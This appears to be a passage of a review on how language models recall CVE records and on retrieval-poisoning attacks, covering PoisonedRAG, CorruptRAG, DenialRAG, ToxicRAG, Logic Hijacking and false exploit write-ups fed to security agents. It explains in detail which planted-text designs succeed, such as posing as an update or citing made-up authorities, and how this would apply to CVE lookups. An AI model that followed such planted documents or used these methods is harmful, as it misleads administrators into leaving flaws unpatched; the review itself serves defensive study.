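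The single match adds little, because 95 of those 100 advisories were about a different flaw, and one would expect ChatGPT to give a different number for a different flaw. The 94% is harder to explain. It would mean that ChatGPT could recall a number from a description but almost never a description from a number. That is possible, but the sample advisory that Abdullah and colleagues print has the CVE number in its first line, and they don't say whether they removed that line before the test. If they left it in, ChatGPT only had to copy the number.

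### Guessing when there is no record to recall

A model that can't recall a CVE record can still be safe to use if its answer makes that clear. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 466 true-or-false statements about CVEs published in 2024, after the training cutoffs of all seven models tested. One statement was that exploiting CVE-2024-0017 requires some action by the user. The models could answer "X" for "I don't know", which was always the right answer when they weren't given the record.

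In *SECURE*, ChatGPT-4 declined to guess 87.9% of the time and Gemini-Pro 86.7%, but Llama3-70B only 27.1% and ChatGPT-3.5 only 8.4%. When the models did guess, they mostly agreed with the statement. ChatGPT-4's result suggests that the complete failure to flag invented numbers in the advisory study was partly due to how the researchers asked.

Guesses can also lean toward "false". In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), a model given no documents answered "false" to every statement about CVEs it had not seen. It scored 59.2% because 59.2% of the statements were false. A score somewhat above half on such questions is therefore not evidence that a model has memorized the records.

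Models also recall little about how CVE records connect to other security catalogues. *CTIConnect* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without retrieval. In one task, models had to name a flaw's weakness type from its CVE description. In another, they had to name a CVE that is an example of a given weakness. Without retrieval, they averaged 0.10 out of 1 on the first task and 0.02 on the second. With a search method designed for the task, the averages were 0.97 and 0.94.

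These questions included a description, so they don't measure recall from a CVE number alone. The 0.02 may also be too harsh, since many CVEs can share one weakness type and a model could name a valid example that isn't in the answer key. Still, even the best closed-book score on the CVE-to-weakness task, Claude Sonnet 4's 0.26, was far below the weakest model's score with ordinary retrieval (0.56).

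The clearest evidence that models do recall published scores from a CVE number is a side result in Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *From Description to Score*. They had six models, among them GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3, work out the properties behind a CVSS score from a flaw's description. On a subset of 1,000 CVEs from 2024, they also added other fields to the prompt. The product identifiers and the weakness type made almost no difference, but the CVE number produced what they call a "large but misleading" improvement. They concluded that the models were recalling the published score, so they left the number out of their main experiment.

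Jafarikhah and colleagues don't give the size of the improvement, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,000 records the models recalled. The models were also given each description with the CVE number, and the two together may trigger recall of a score that the number alone would not. Even so, the result is evidence that models recall something about individual CVEs. Larger models trained on later data probably recall more of them than ChatGPT did in 2024.

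### The same question with the wrong record

If a model has no memory of a record, it has no way to notice that a search has returned the wrong one. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) tested this case in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, using three open models, Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.2-3B. They chose 500 CVEs with CVSS scores above 8.5, 50 from each year between 2016 and 2025. They always asked how an attacker could exploit the CVE, and identified it only by its number.

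Each model answered once with nothing retrieved and once with each of three texts. The correct text was the NVD description of the CVE. The generic text was a short definition of a CVE. The wrong text was the description of a different CVE with the same final digits but a different year. Fayyazi and colleagues based the wrong text on a mistake they had seen in ChatGPT's web search. When they asked about a nonexistent number such as CVE-2027-30066, the search often returned records numbered 30066 from other years.

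The paper prints Gemma's four answers for CVE-2024-5756, an SQL injection flaw in Email Subscribers by Icegram Express, a newsletter plugin for WordPress. The plugin doesn't properly clean a value called `db` before putting it into a database query, so an attacker without an account can add commands to the query and extract sensitive data. The last three columns of the table give the LEA shares, which are meant to show where each answer came from.

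| Text in the prompt | Flaw that Gemma described | Memory | Document | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remote code execution in VMware ESXi through its OpenSLP service | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Definition of a CVE | The same ESXi flaw, with advice to disable OpenSLP | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Another CVE's description | Forged requests in the WordPress plugin Digital Publications | 73% | 18% | 9% |
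| Correct NVD description | SQL injection in Email Subscribers by Icegram Express | 35% | 55% | 10% |

Without a retrieved record, Gemma attributed the number to ESXi, a product for running virtual machines that is unrelated to WordPress. Its account closely resembles a real ESXi flaw, CVE-2021-21974, so the model may have attached a flaw from its training data to a number it hadn't learned. Bhusal and colleagues suspected the same kind of mix-up in some of the wrong guesses in their test. Given the wrong record, Gemma dropped the ESXi account and described the wrong plugin under CVE-2024-5756, with no sign of doubt. An administrator who relied on that answer would look for a plugin they may not have and leave the vulnerable one running.

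### How LEA divides up an answer

To go beyond single examples, Fayyazi and colleagues measured how much of each answer came from the document. Their measure, LEA, uses the vectors a model assigns to the tokens it reads and writes.

It relies on the rank of a set of vectors, which is the largest number of vectors in it that are independent of each other. A vector adds nothing to the rank if it is a sum of multiples of the others. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the first two.

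Let $Q$ be the vectors of the question, $D$ those of the document, and $y_i$ the vector of the $i$-th token in an answer of $L$ tokens. LEA makes two checks for every token in the answer:

$$\delta_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if adding } y_i \text{ to } Q \text{ raises the rank}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$\delta'_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if adding } y_i \text{ to } Q \text{ and } D \text{ together raises the rank}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

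If the token's vector is new in both checks ($\delta_i=1$, $\delta'_i=1$), LEA credits the token to the model's memory. If it is new next to the question but no longer new once the document is there ($\delta_i=1$, $\delta'_i=0$), LEA credits it to the document. If it isn't new even next to the question ($\delta_i=0$, $\delta'_i=0$), LEA credits it to the question. The document share, for instance, is

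$$A^{\text{doc}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\left[\delta_i=1 \text{ and } \delta'_i=0\right]$$

The three shares add up to 100% because the remaining combination ($\delta_i=0$, $\delta'_i=1$) can't occur. Anything that could be built before adding vectors can still be built afterward.

For many comparisons, Fayyazi and colleagues first removed common words such as "the" and every token whose probability did not rise when the document was in the prompt. In one answer, the document raised the probability of "exploits" from 0.001 to 0.770, so they kept that token. The digits of the year in the CVE number had a probability of 1 with or without the document, so the filter removed them.

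With a cut-off of 12% to 13% on the document share, LEA separated answers based on the correct description from answers based on the generic text or on nothing. It was right on 93% to 97% of a held-out fifth of the data, depending on the model. It could not tell correct records from wrong ones, because the shares were nearly the same for answers based on either, across all 500 CVEs, old and new. Fayyazi and colleagues concluded that the models don't distinguish individual CVEs and often treat whatever the search returned as correct.

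### Why the shares mostly count shared words

LEA's shares probably reflect mostly how many words the answer has in common with the document, although they look like a measurement of what happened inside the model.

Fayyazi and colleagues took the vectors from layer 0, before any of the model's layers have processed the text. They describe each vector as the sum of one part for the token and one for its position in the text. This is true of some older models, but Llama, Mistral and Gemma models use rotary position encoding, which introduces position later, when the model compares tokens with one another. In these models, a layer 0 vector represents only the token, so the word "plugin" has the same vector wherever it occurs.

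These vectors are thousands of numbers long, while a short question, description and answer contain at most a few hundred different tokens, so one token's vector is very unlikely to be a linear combination of the others. In practice, a token raises the rank unless the same token is already there. A token in the answer therefore counts towards the question if it also occurs in the question, towards the document if it occurs in the document but not the question, and towards memory if it occurs in neither.

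Gemma's correct answer on CVE-2024-5756 describes an attacker "injecting malicious SQL code". LEA counts "SQL" towards the document because the word is in the NVD description, and counts "malicious" and "code" towards memory because they aren't, although Gemma was plainly paraphrasing the record. Fayyazi and colleagues designed LEA partly to handle security terms that have several names, such as "cross-site scripting" and "XSS". It can't do this at layer 0, because the model has not yet done any of the processing that would relate the two names.

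The ranks that Fayyazi and colleagues report fit this reading. For two CVEs and all three models, the rank at layer 0 was between 45% and 68% of the number of tokens, which is about what one would expect if roughly half the tokens in a short technical text are repeats. If the vectors contained positions, two copies of the same word would have different vectors and the rank should be close to 100%. It rises to between 86% and 99% in the next layers and to 100% after that. Fayyazi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that models treat tokens as increasingly independent. A simpler explanation is that after the first layer, the vector for each copy of a word contains some information about its position and neighbours.

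The table of Gemma's answers contains even stronger evidence. Fayyazi and colleagues calculated LEA for all four rows against the correct NVD description, including the rows in which Gemma never saw it. Gemma wrote the ESXi answer without that description, yet LEA attributes 18% of the answer to it. That 18% must come from wording that the two texts happen to share.

The argument about rotary encoding is based on how these models are built. Nobody seems to have tested it by counting shared tokens and comparing the totals with LEA's, which would be easy to do. If the totals match, some of the paper's other findings also need a different explanation. For example, Fayyazi and colleagues found a larger memory share for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, and inferred that it relies more on what it learned in training. The model may instead have reworded the document more or written longer answers.

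The probability filter is a sounder part of the method because it detects an effect of the document on the model. But it removes the tokens that were at least as likely without the document, so the shares among the remaining tokens can't show how much of the whole answer the model would have written from memory.

### What the wrong-record result still supports

Even as a count of shared words, LEA gives some evidence that the models followed the wrong record. An answer based on memory would have shared few words with the wrong record, just as the ESXi answer shared few with the true description. But the models reused the wording of wrong records about as much as they reused the wording of correct ones. The printed answer about Digital Publications is an example of this reuse.

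Word overlap can't distinguish an answer that accepts a record from one that repeats its wording to reject it. Fayyazi and colleagues don't report how many of the 500 answers described the wrong flaw, and they didn't first check which CVEs each model knew. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models wrongly defer to a record, and the claim that they "often" follow wrong records rests on the word overlap and the examples.

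The NVD description of CVE-2024-5756 doesn't mention its own number. If the wrong descriptions also left out their numbers, the prompt contained a question about one CVE and an unlabelled description of a flaw. It would be natural to assume that the description belonged to that CVE, and a person who had never heard of CVE-2024-5756 would probably do the same. Deployed systems often keep the CVE number with each chunk, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model would notice if that number differed from the one in the question.

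A model that could name a CVE from its description should notice when the description belongs to another number. The three models in the LEA experiment showed no general sign of noticing, even on older CVEs that could have been in their training data. This makes copying a more likely explanation for the 94% in the advisory study, but not a certain one, because the three models are different from ChatGPT and mostly smaller.

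No one appears to have published a repeat of the wrong-record experiment on larger current models. Repeating it would not be difficult, even though LEA requires access to a model's internal vectors, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. A researcher could instead read the answers and count how many describe the wrong flaw.

Cheng and colleagues provide the closest evidence on a larger model. They grouped 100 selected questions by whether the search had returned the right evidence. With the right evidence, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 89%, and the weaker pair, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4, scored 61%. With the wrong evidence, GPT-5 scored 42% and Llama-3-8B scored 18%. Cheng and colleagues attribute GPT-5's partial recovery to its trained-in knowledge.

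That recovery is probably weak evidence of how well the model remembers CVE records. GPT-5's closed-book score was 0.15 or lower on each of the four tasks that link one catalogue entry to another, including both CVE tasks. It was 0.83 on naming the attack techniques in a passage from a threat report, where the passage contains most of what the model needs. A model given wrong evidence can reach 42% much more easily on questions of that kind.

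On that same task, ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5's score from 0.83 to 0.74 because it added entries that were similar to the right ones but wrong. This is a mild case of a fairly recent model wrongly deferring to retrieved security data. A search method that first split the passage into separate actions raised the score to 0.90.

### When there is no memory to conflict with

For most CVE numbers, then, the model may have no memory that a document could conflict with. Without one, it can't wrongly override the document, and it can wrongly defer only in the weaker sense of ignoring general reasons for doubt. *ClashEval* found that models were less likely to follow a false document when they were more confident in their own answer. A model that doesn't know a record lacks that protection, unless it is confident in an answer it has made up.

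This makes conflicts harder to study with CVE data than with capital cities. None of the 100 advisories that ChatGPT wrote from real CVE numbers was even "quite similar" to the original. If an experimenter dropped the records that the model got wrong, a random sample of 100 might leave nothing to test. Experimenters need either thousands of records or a selection of well-known ones, and results from well-known records don't show how a model handles the rest.

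A consistent closed-book answer doesn't prove that a model has memorized a record, either. Gemma produced the ESXi story both with nothing retrieved and with the generic text. An experimenter who took that story for a memory would count Gemma's switch to the correct plugin as a successful update of outdated knowledge, but Gemma switched just as readily to the wrong plugin.

A wrong answer doesn't always mean that a model trusted its trained-in knowledge over a correct record. In *SECURE*, all seven models were given the record of CVE-2024-36039 and still accepted the statement that the flaw came from badly handled JSON values, when the record said it came from the keys. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a model rejected a true statement about Firefox for iOS although the first retrieved document confirmed it. The paper attributes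 this to missing sentence breaks and to the word "Focus", which may have made the model confuse the browser with a different one. Both CVEs date from 2024, and at least the models in *SECURE* couldn't have learned about them in training. Without that information, a reader could mistake these errors for cases where trained-in knowledge wrongly overrode the record.

For an unfamiliar CVE, a model still has general knowledge of products and kinds of flaws. Jafarikhah and colleagues' main experiment gives an idea of how useful that knowledge is. From the description alone, GPT-5 correctly judged how an attacker reaches the flaw in 88% of over 31,000 records. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right in 73%. On loss of availability, GPT-5 was right in 68%, against 40% for the most common answer. On how difficult the attack is, it was less than one percentage point better than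 the most common answer.

A model with this knowledge could notice that a record describes an attack over the internet but lists it as one that needs physical access. It would be less reliable on the damage ratings, and asking several models wouldn't help much, because all six got the availability rating wrong on the same 28.7% of records. The models in *SECURE* also couldn't reliably check the final score against its vector. On average, ChatGPT-4's answers were off by 0.81 points and the other models' by up to 1.82. Newer models, or any model that can run a calculator program, should do better.

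A model cannot infer affected version numbers from general knowledge. The flaw in Email Subscribers affects all versions up to 5.7.23, but a model could not tell from what it knows about SQL injection or WordPress that a document listing 5.7.22 was wrong. If it has never learned the record, its answer about the version depends entirely on the document it receives.

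## Attacks that plant one or a few documents in a corpus

An attacker who can add a document to the corpus may be able to choose a model's answer about a CVE record the model never learned. Researchers have tested such planted documents since 2024, first with several per question and later with one. The tests used general questions, such as who wrote a carol or how many episodes a television season had, rather than questions about CVE records.

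Most of these experiments use the same three public question sets. Natural Questions has Wikipedia questions that can usually be answered from one passage, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several facts, and MS-MARCO has web search queries.

### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

This line of work starts with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), in which an attacker picks some questions, chooses a false answer for each, and adds a few texts to the corpus. The attacker can't read the rest of the corpus and can't inspect or query the language model. The attacker has a copy of the embedding model in the "white-box" version and knows nothing about it in the "black-box" version. An attacker might get texts into a corpus by editing Wikipedia, running a website that the system's operator collects pages from, or working at the company that owns the corpus.

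Zou and colleagues write the attacker's aim as an optimisation problem. Let $Q_1,\dots,Q_M$ be the questions, $R_i$ the false answer chosen for $Q_i$, $\mathcal{D}$ the clean corpus and $\Gamma$ the set of planted texts. Let $\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ be the $k$ texts that the search returns for $Q_i$ from the enlarged corpus. The attacker wants the $\Gamma$ that achieves

$$\max_{\Gamma}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i,\ \mathcal{E}(Q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big]$$

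An attacker who can see neither the model nor the corpus can't maximise the attack success rate directly, so Zou and colleagues instead set two conditions for each planted text. Under the retrieval condition, the text must be similar enough to the question to rank among the $k$ best matches. Under the generation condition, the model must give the false answer when the text is its only context. They reason that a text that produces the false answer on its own is also more likely to produce it alongside other retrieved texts.

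On Natural Questions, they also tried texts that met only one of the conditions. Texts that met only the retrieval condition took all five places in the prompt but produced the false answer to 3% of the questions. Texts written only for the generation condition took about half the places and produced the false answer to 69%. Texts written for both produced it for 97%. On HotpotQA, the generation condition alone was enough, presumably because a false passage about the right subject already resembles the question.

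The 97% success rate is for the black-box version of the attack on PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, using 100 questions from Natural Questions. The attacker planted five texts per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. With larger corpora, the rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. GPT-4 was no more resistant than PaLM 2 on Natural Questions. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of their answers changed.

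### One planted text among five

A few false texts planted among millions can displace almost all the correct documents a model would otherwise see, because the model receives only five retrieved texts. On Natural Questions, 96% of those retrieved texts were false.

Zou and colleagues also controlled how many of the five retrieved texts were planted ones. The table gives the attack success rates.

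| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted text therefore succeeded about half the time. Zou and colleagues suspect that when it failed, the model had answered from the clean texts. In one failed attack, GPT-4 named the real author of the carol "What Child Is This?" because a clean passage in the prompt named him. Retrieving more texts weakened the attack for the same reason, but with 50 retrieved and only five of them planted, it still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

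The clean texts in a prompt counter a planted document less than their number would suggest, because many of them don't support the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined the top five results for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset in a system that no one had attacked. For most questions, fewer than three of the five results supported the correct answer.

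### What the 97% says about memory

PoisonedRAG's success rates don't measure how often planted documents overrode a model's trained-in knowledge, because Zou and colleagues don't report how the models answered without retrieved documents. They report that before the attack, the system answered 70% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. But it used retrieved documents for those answers too, so the model might have answered fewer correctly without them.

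These figures still put bounds on how many correct answers the attack overturned. On Natural Questions, the system was already wrong on about 30 of the 100 questions, and a single planted text succeeded on 48. It therefore overturned between 18 and 48 of the about 70 correct answers (26% to 69%), depending on how many of its 48 successes were on questions the system already got wrong. Five planted texts overturned at least 67 of the 70.

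The prompt also included instructions to answer from the supplied texts and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer, so a model that followed the false text was following instructions. Sun and colleagues found that such instructions don't fully control how much a model uses its memory, but an experiment with this prompt can't show whether a model followed the false text because of the instructions or because it treated the text as true.

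When planted texts happened to mention the true answer, the model sometimes gave it even if all five texts were false, which was one sign that it was drawing on its trained-in knowledge. GPT-3.5 correctly named the acetate ion this way. Zou and colleagues concluded that the attack would work better if planted texts left out the true answer, but later attacks included it on purpose.

### Naming the true answer in order to reject it

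Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to planting one text per question. In their attack, CorruptRAG, this text presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. They designed the text to counter the clean texts in the prompt and to exploit what they describe as language models' tendency to favor recent information. One version uses fixed wording, and in the other a language model rewrites the claim as ordinary prose.

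In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a blunter approach, in which the attacker writes a passage of at most 100 words that names the true answer, calls it a mistake and gives a reason for the mistake. They compared it with four earlier methods on eight models, using 100 questions from each question set. They kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, so every successful attack overturned a correct answer. This is a stricter test than PoisonedRAG's, but it still doesn't show whether the correct answer had come from the model's memory or from a document.

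The table shows their success rates for five of the eight models, averaged over the three question sets. The authorities column covers AuthChain, which backs the false answer with made-up experts or institutions. The last column covers a text meant to direct the model's answer with an instruction instead of misinformation.

| Model | False answer only | Made-up authorities | True answer rejected | True answer called outdated | Injected instruction |
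|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 90% | 77% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 69% | 84% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 40% | 79% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 52% | 52% | 37% |

Rejecting the true answer worked best on Mistral-7B, a small model. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, it worked no better than stating the false answer alone. Calling the true answer outdated nearly doubled the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5, and the rate reached 91% on HotpotQA. GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer more often than the older GPT-4o did with every method, so newer models weren't always more resistant.

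Zhurekbay and colleagues tested which parts of the passage mattered by removing some of them and repeating the test on four of the models (Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash). The full passage succeeded on about 75% of questions. A passage that described a correction without naming the true answer succeeded on about 67%, and one with no rejection succeeded on 58%. Naming the true answer therefore strengthened a passage that rejected it, although the true answer had weakened PoisonedRAG's texts when it appeared in them by accident.

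Clean documents also gave less protection than they had against PoisonedRAG. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B gave the false answer to 87% of questions when it received only the planted passage, and to 93% when it also received 19 clean passages. The figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B were 86% and 83%. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't repeat this test on the larger models, which may make better use of the clean passages.

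### Texts that pose as an update

Two later attacks plant texts that present the true answer as formerly correct and describe how it changed.

The planted text in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes invented events that overturned the old answer, then lists several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. On four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. On the same models, the fixed-wording version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 28% to 58% of questions and the rewritten version on 55% to 77%.

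The first two ToxicRAG results come from a tiny corpus. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 planted ones. False passages made up nearly half of the corpus and 47% of what the search returned. The experiment tests how well the planted passages persuade a model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a search would find them among millions of others.

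Planted texts were harder to retrieve on MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 clean passages. The search returned a ToxicRAG text for only 66% of the questions, but the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%, so the models gave the false answer nearly every time a planted text was retrieved. The search returned the rewritten CorruptRAG texts for 83% of the questions, but they succeeded about equally often overall, so ToxicRAG's texts were more convincing once retrieved.

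ToxicRAG's lead over the other attacks is less certain. Lu and colleagues ran each test once, possibly with different questions for different attacks. In a later comparison of search programs, one run used nominally the same model, search program and settings as the main experiment on Natural Questions, but its success rate was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than any of ToxicRAG's margins over its closest rival, which ranged from 0 to 11 points.

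Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a similar attack in October, in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*. The planted text describes the true answer as the established one and the false answer as a later official correction. They tested the attack with the full corpora. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, it succeeded on 82% of questions from Natural Questions, 82% from HotpotQA and 40% from MS-MARCO. Llama-3-70B was hardly more resistant, with rates of 74%, 81% and 50%. The lowest rate was 24%, for Gemma-4-12B on MS-MARCO.

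Unlike the other attackers, this one first asks the target system six questions, partly to learn which sources it relies on. Without the questions, success fell by 9 points on Natural Questions and 5 on HotpotQA and rose by 1 on MS-MARCO. All three differences could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the questions help.

Zhao and colleagues then separately tested the effects of how the planted text treats the true answer and whether it explains how the correction came about. The table gives success rates for LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100 questions from Natural Questions.

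| Treatment of the true answer | With an account of the correction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted as the earlier answer | 82% | 65% |
| Rejected as wrong | 73% | 64% |
| Not mentioned | 60% | 55% |

Both parts had an effect, and the effect was largest when they were combined. The account of the correction added 17 points when the text accepted the true answer and only 5 when it left that answer out. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' results from adding reasons to a contradicting passage. It is less certain that accepting the true answer works better than rejecting it. On 15 questions only the accepting text succeeded, and on 6 only the rejecting text did, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.078$).

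Zhao and colleagues argue that current models resist open contradiction but accept an authoritative update. Their ablation supports this only weakly, because it used an 8-billion-parameter model and open contradiction still succeeded on 73% of questions. GPT-5.5's behaviour in the DenialRAG experiments is better evidence, but Zhao and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so nobody has yet tried their texts on GPT-5.5.

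### How researchers count a success

The rates in these papers aren't directly comparable, partly because the researchers score answers differently. Zou et al. and Zhurekbay et al. counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to dismiss it. When Zou et al. checked GPT-4's replies by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one miscounted reply, GPT-4 gave the false composer of a musical as correct "in an alternate universe" and then named the real one.

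Zhao and colleagues instead had a language model judge whether the reply endorsed the false answer, and a manual check of 150 judgments found 98% of them correct. Like Zhurekbay and colleagues, they ran the older attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B. With one text that only stated the false answer, Zhurekbay and colleagues recorded success rates of 56%, 55% and 47% on the three question sets, while Zhao and colleagues recorded 34%, 33% and 14%. The two studies also selected questions differently and used different planted texts, so scoring may not explain the whole gap.

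The looser count is a particular problem for texts that contain both answers. A careful model might reasonably tell the user that older sources give one answer and a newer one gives another, and the count would record that reply as a success. Some of GPT-5.5's 79% could consist of such replies.

### Why a claim to be newer is hard to reject

CorruptRAG, ToxicRAG and Logic Hijacking all imitate genuine corrections by claiming to replace an earlier statement. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest why this works on a model that resists plain denial. The model's memory contradicts a claim that the remembered answer was never true, but it doesn't help the model judge a claim that the answer was true until recently, because the model would remember the old answer whether or not it had changed.

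Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Let $U$ mean that the answer changed after the training cutoff, and let $m$ mean that the model remembers the old answer. Then

$$\frac{P(U\mid m)}{P(\neg U\mid m)}=\frac{P(m\mid U)}{P(m\mid \neg U)}\cdot\frac{P(U)}{P(\neg U)}$$

A model that learned the old answer before the cutoff would remember it whether or not the answer changed afterwards, so the first fraction on the right is about 1 and the memory barely changes the odds. Older passages in the same prompt have the same weakness, since they would also give the old answer even if it had changed later. A claim of recency can therefore cancel the evidence from both the model's memory and the correct documents, and the experiments don't show which of the two GPT-5.5 would otherwise have relied on.

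That leaves the last fraction, which is how often facts of that kind change, and any information the model has about the source. The composer of a famous theme tune almost never changes, so a model has good grounds to reject a text about a recent reattribution. GPT-5.5 apparently gave this little weight. The fix for a recent vulnerability changes often, as Log4Shell's did, so a model has less reason to reject a false update to a CVE record.

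Genuine corrections, such as Apache's revised Log4Shell advice, look the same as planted documents. A model trained to distrust such texts would follow fewer planted ones but wrongly override more real corrections. A system can't tell the two apart by their wording, so it would need evidence from outside the text, such as who published it and when.

The effect of the recency claim by itself is still uncertain. A future date made little difference to Llama-2-70B in Su and colleagues' experiments, but that model already followed most plain misinformation. The claim presumably matters most for models that reject plain misinformation. The GPT-5.5 comparison is consistent with this, but the two kinds of planted text also differed in length and phrasing. A cleaner test would change only whether the text presents the old answer as outdated or as mistaken.

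### Reworded questions and split documents

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that real systems are harder to attack than most of these experiments suggest. Attackers usually write a text for one exact question, and they report that even slightly rephrasing the question can halve an attack's effect. Splitting documents into chunks can also weaken an attack, because it can separate the part of the planted text that resembles the question from the part that persuades the model. Earlier tests mostly avoided this problem because their documents were very short.

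Other experiments found smaller losses from rephrasing. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each question in five ways, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. For attacks that planted a single text, Zhurekbay and colleagues recorded drops of at most 19 points, and in a few cases the success rate rose. Rephrasing generally lowered success across the experiments, but the size of the drop varied, perhaps because the attacks differed or because some rewordings strayed further from the original questions.

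Zou and colleagues also tested their attack on an agent that wrote its own search queries and could search several times before answering. Planting five texts per question succeeded for 72%, 58% and 52% of the questions in the three question sets, well below the rates for a single search.

Hu and colleagues trained a language model to write planted texts that survive rephrasing and chunking. They report that, under realistic conditions, these texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing false facts. In their view, an operator who tests a system with the older attacks and sees them fail may wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

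### What changes when the question contains a CVE number

Whether a planted document meets the retrieval condition depends heavily on how a security assistant looks up a CVE. If the assistant takes the CVE number from the question and fetches that entry from NVD, a planted web page cannot be retrieved. The attacker would have to alter the NVD record or a source that feeds it.

If the system instead searches a mixed collection of advisories, blog posts and forum threads, the CVE number makes the attacker's task easier. Keyword search weights CVE numbers heavily, so any page that contains the right one is likely to rank well. The closest evidence from these experiments comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also tested their attack with the keyword score BM25. With BM25, its lead over the older attacks was largest on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but those questions contained ordinary words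 and names and no unique identifiers.

A CVE number also stays the same however a user phrases the question, so rephrasing should disrupt an attack less than Hu and colleagues found. Chunking could still disrupt it. If an article gives the number only in its title, a chunk containing the fixed version several paragraphs later would be hard to find. Legitimate advisories have the same problem unless the system attaches the number to every chunk.

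The number of accurate pages competing with a planted one would vary widely between vulnerabilities. A search for Log4Shell returns many accurate pages, and a model has probably also learned the main facts. For a flaw in a little-used plugin, the collection may hold only the official record and one or two copies of it. If the system discards pages about other CVEs, a single planted page could be half of what the model sees. In PoisonedRAG's test, the attack succeeded about half the time when one of five texts was false, and 64% to 76% of the time when two were.

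When the model has little trained-in knowledge of a flaw, the main obstacle to the attack would be the official record in the same prompt. A planted page could present that record as out of date, and official records sometimes are, as happened with the Log4Shell entries. Because a model can't safely assume that the official source is newer or more accurate, a fake write-up of a flaw is more plausible than a fake correction about a Christmas carol.

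Anyone who repeats these experiments on CVE records will also need a stricter way to count successes. Good security advice often names the wrong version to warn against it, and the method that Zou and colleagues and Zhurekbay and colleagues used would count such a warning as a successful attack. For example, if the attacker's answer were Log4j 2.15.0, a reply that told the administrator not to stop at 2.15.0 would count.

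## False exploit write-ups given to security agents

A security agent is a language model that can run commands, open web pages and execute code, so it acts on what it reads. Researchers and companies build these agents to look for ways into a system before attackers do. Many agents search collections of write-ups, in which people describe how they exploited a flaw or solved a practice exercise. If a write-up is false, the agent may stop testing a vulnerable server.

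*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) is the most direct test so far of a single planted document about software flaws. Park and colleagues gave agents write-ups that contained a false technical claim and measured the poison adoption rate, the share of cases in which the agent's plan depended on a claim found only in the planted write-up. They didn't count cases in which an agent repeated the claim in order to dismiss it, which avoids the miscounting in earlier attack studies. The paper reports no closed-book answers, so it doesn't show what the agents knew beforehand.

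### Write-ups handed over and write-ups found by search

The attacker in this test can publish on GitHub, a blog or a forum, but has no access to the agent, its model or its search program. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write. The agent's corpus held 8,651 write-ups, and its search combined keyword and vector rankings. Park and colleagues mainly tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and checked selected results on GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

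Eleven of the targets were challenges from Dreamhack, a Korean site for hacking competitions. Each challenge is a deliberately vulnerable program that the player has to break into. Most of the write-ups are in Korean, so there are few English ones to contradict a false one. The other targets were eleven real CVEs and three exercises from PortSwigger, a company whose training labs have many public walkthroughs. The PortSwigger exercises were meant as controls, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

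In some runs, Park and colleagues put the false write-up directly in the prompt with the challenge's files. This setup, which they call "oracle retrieval", tests only whether the agent believes the document. The agent still didn't believe some write-ups. Opus 4 adopted some claims that Opus 4.6 rejected, and both models adopted others, but Park and colleagues don't report how many challenges fell into each group.

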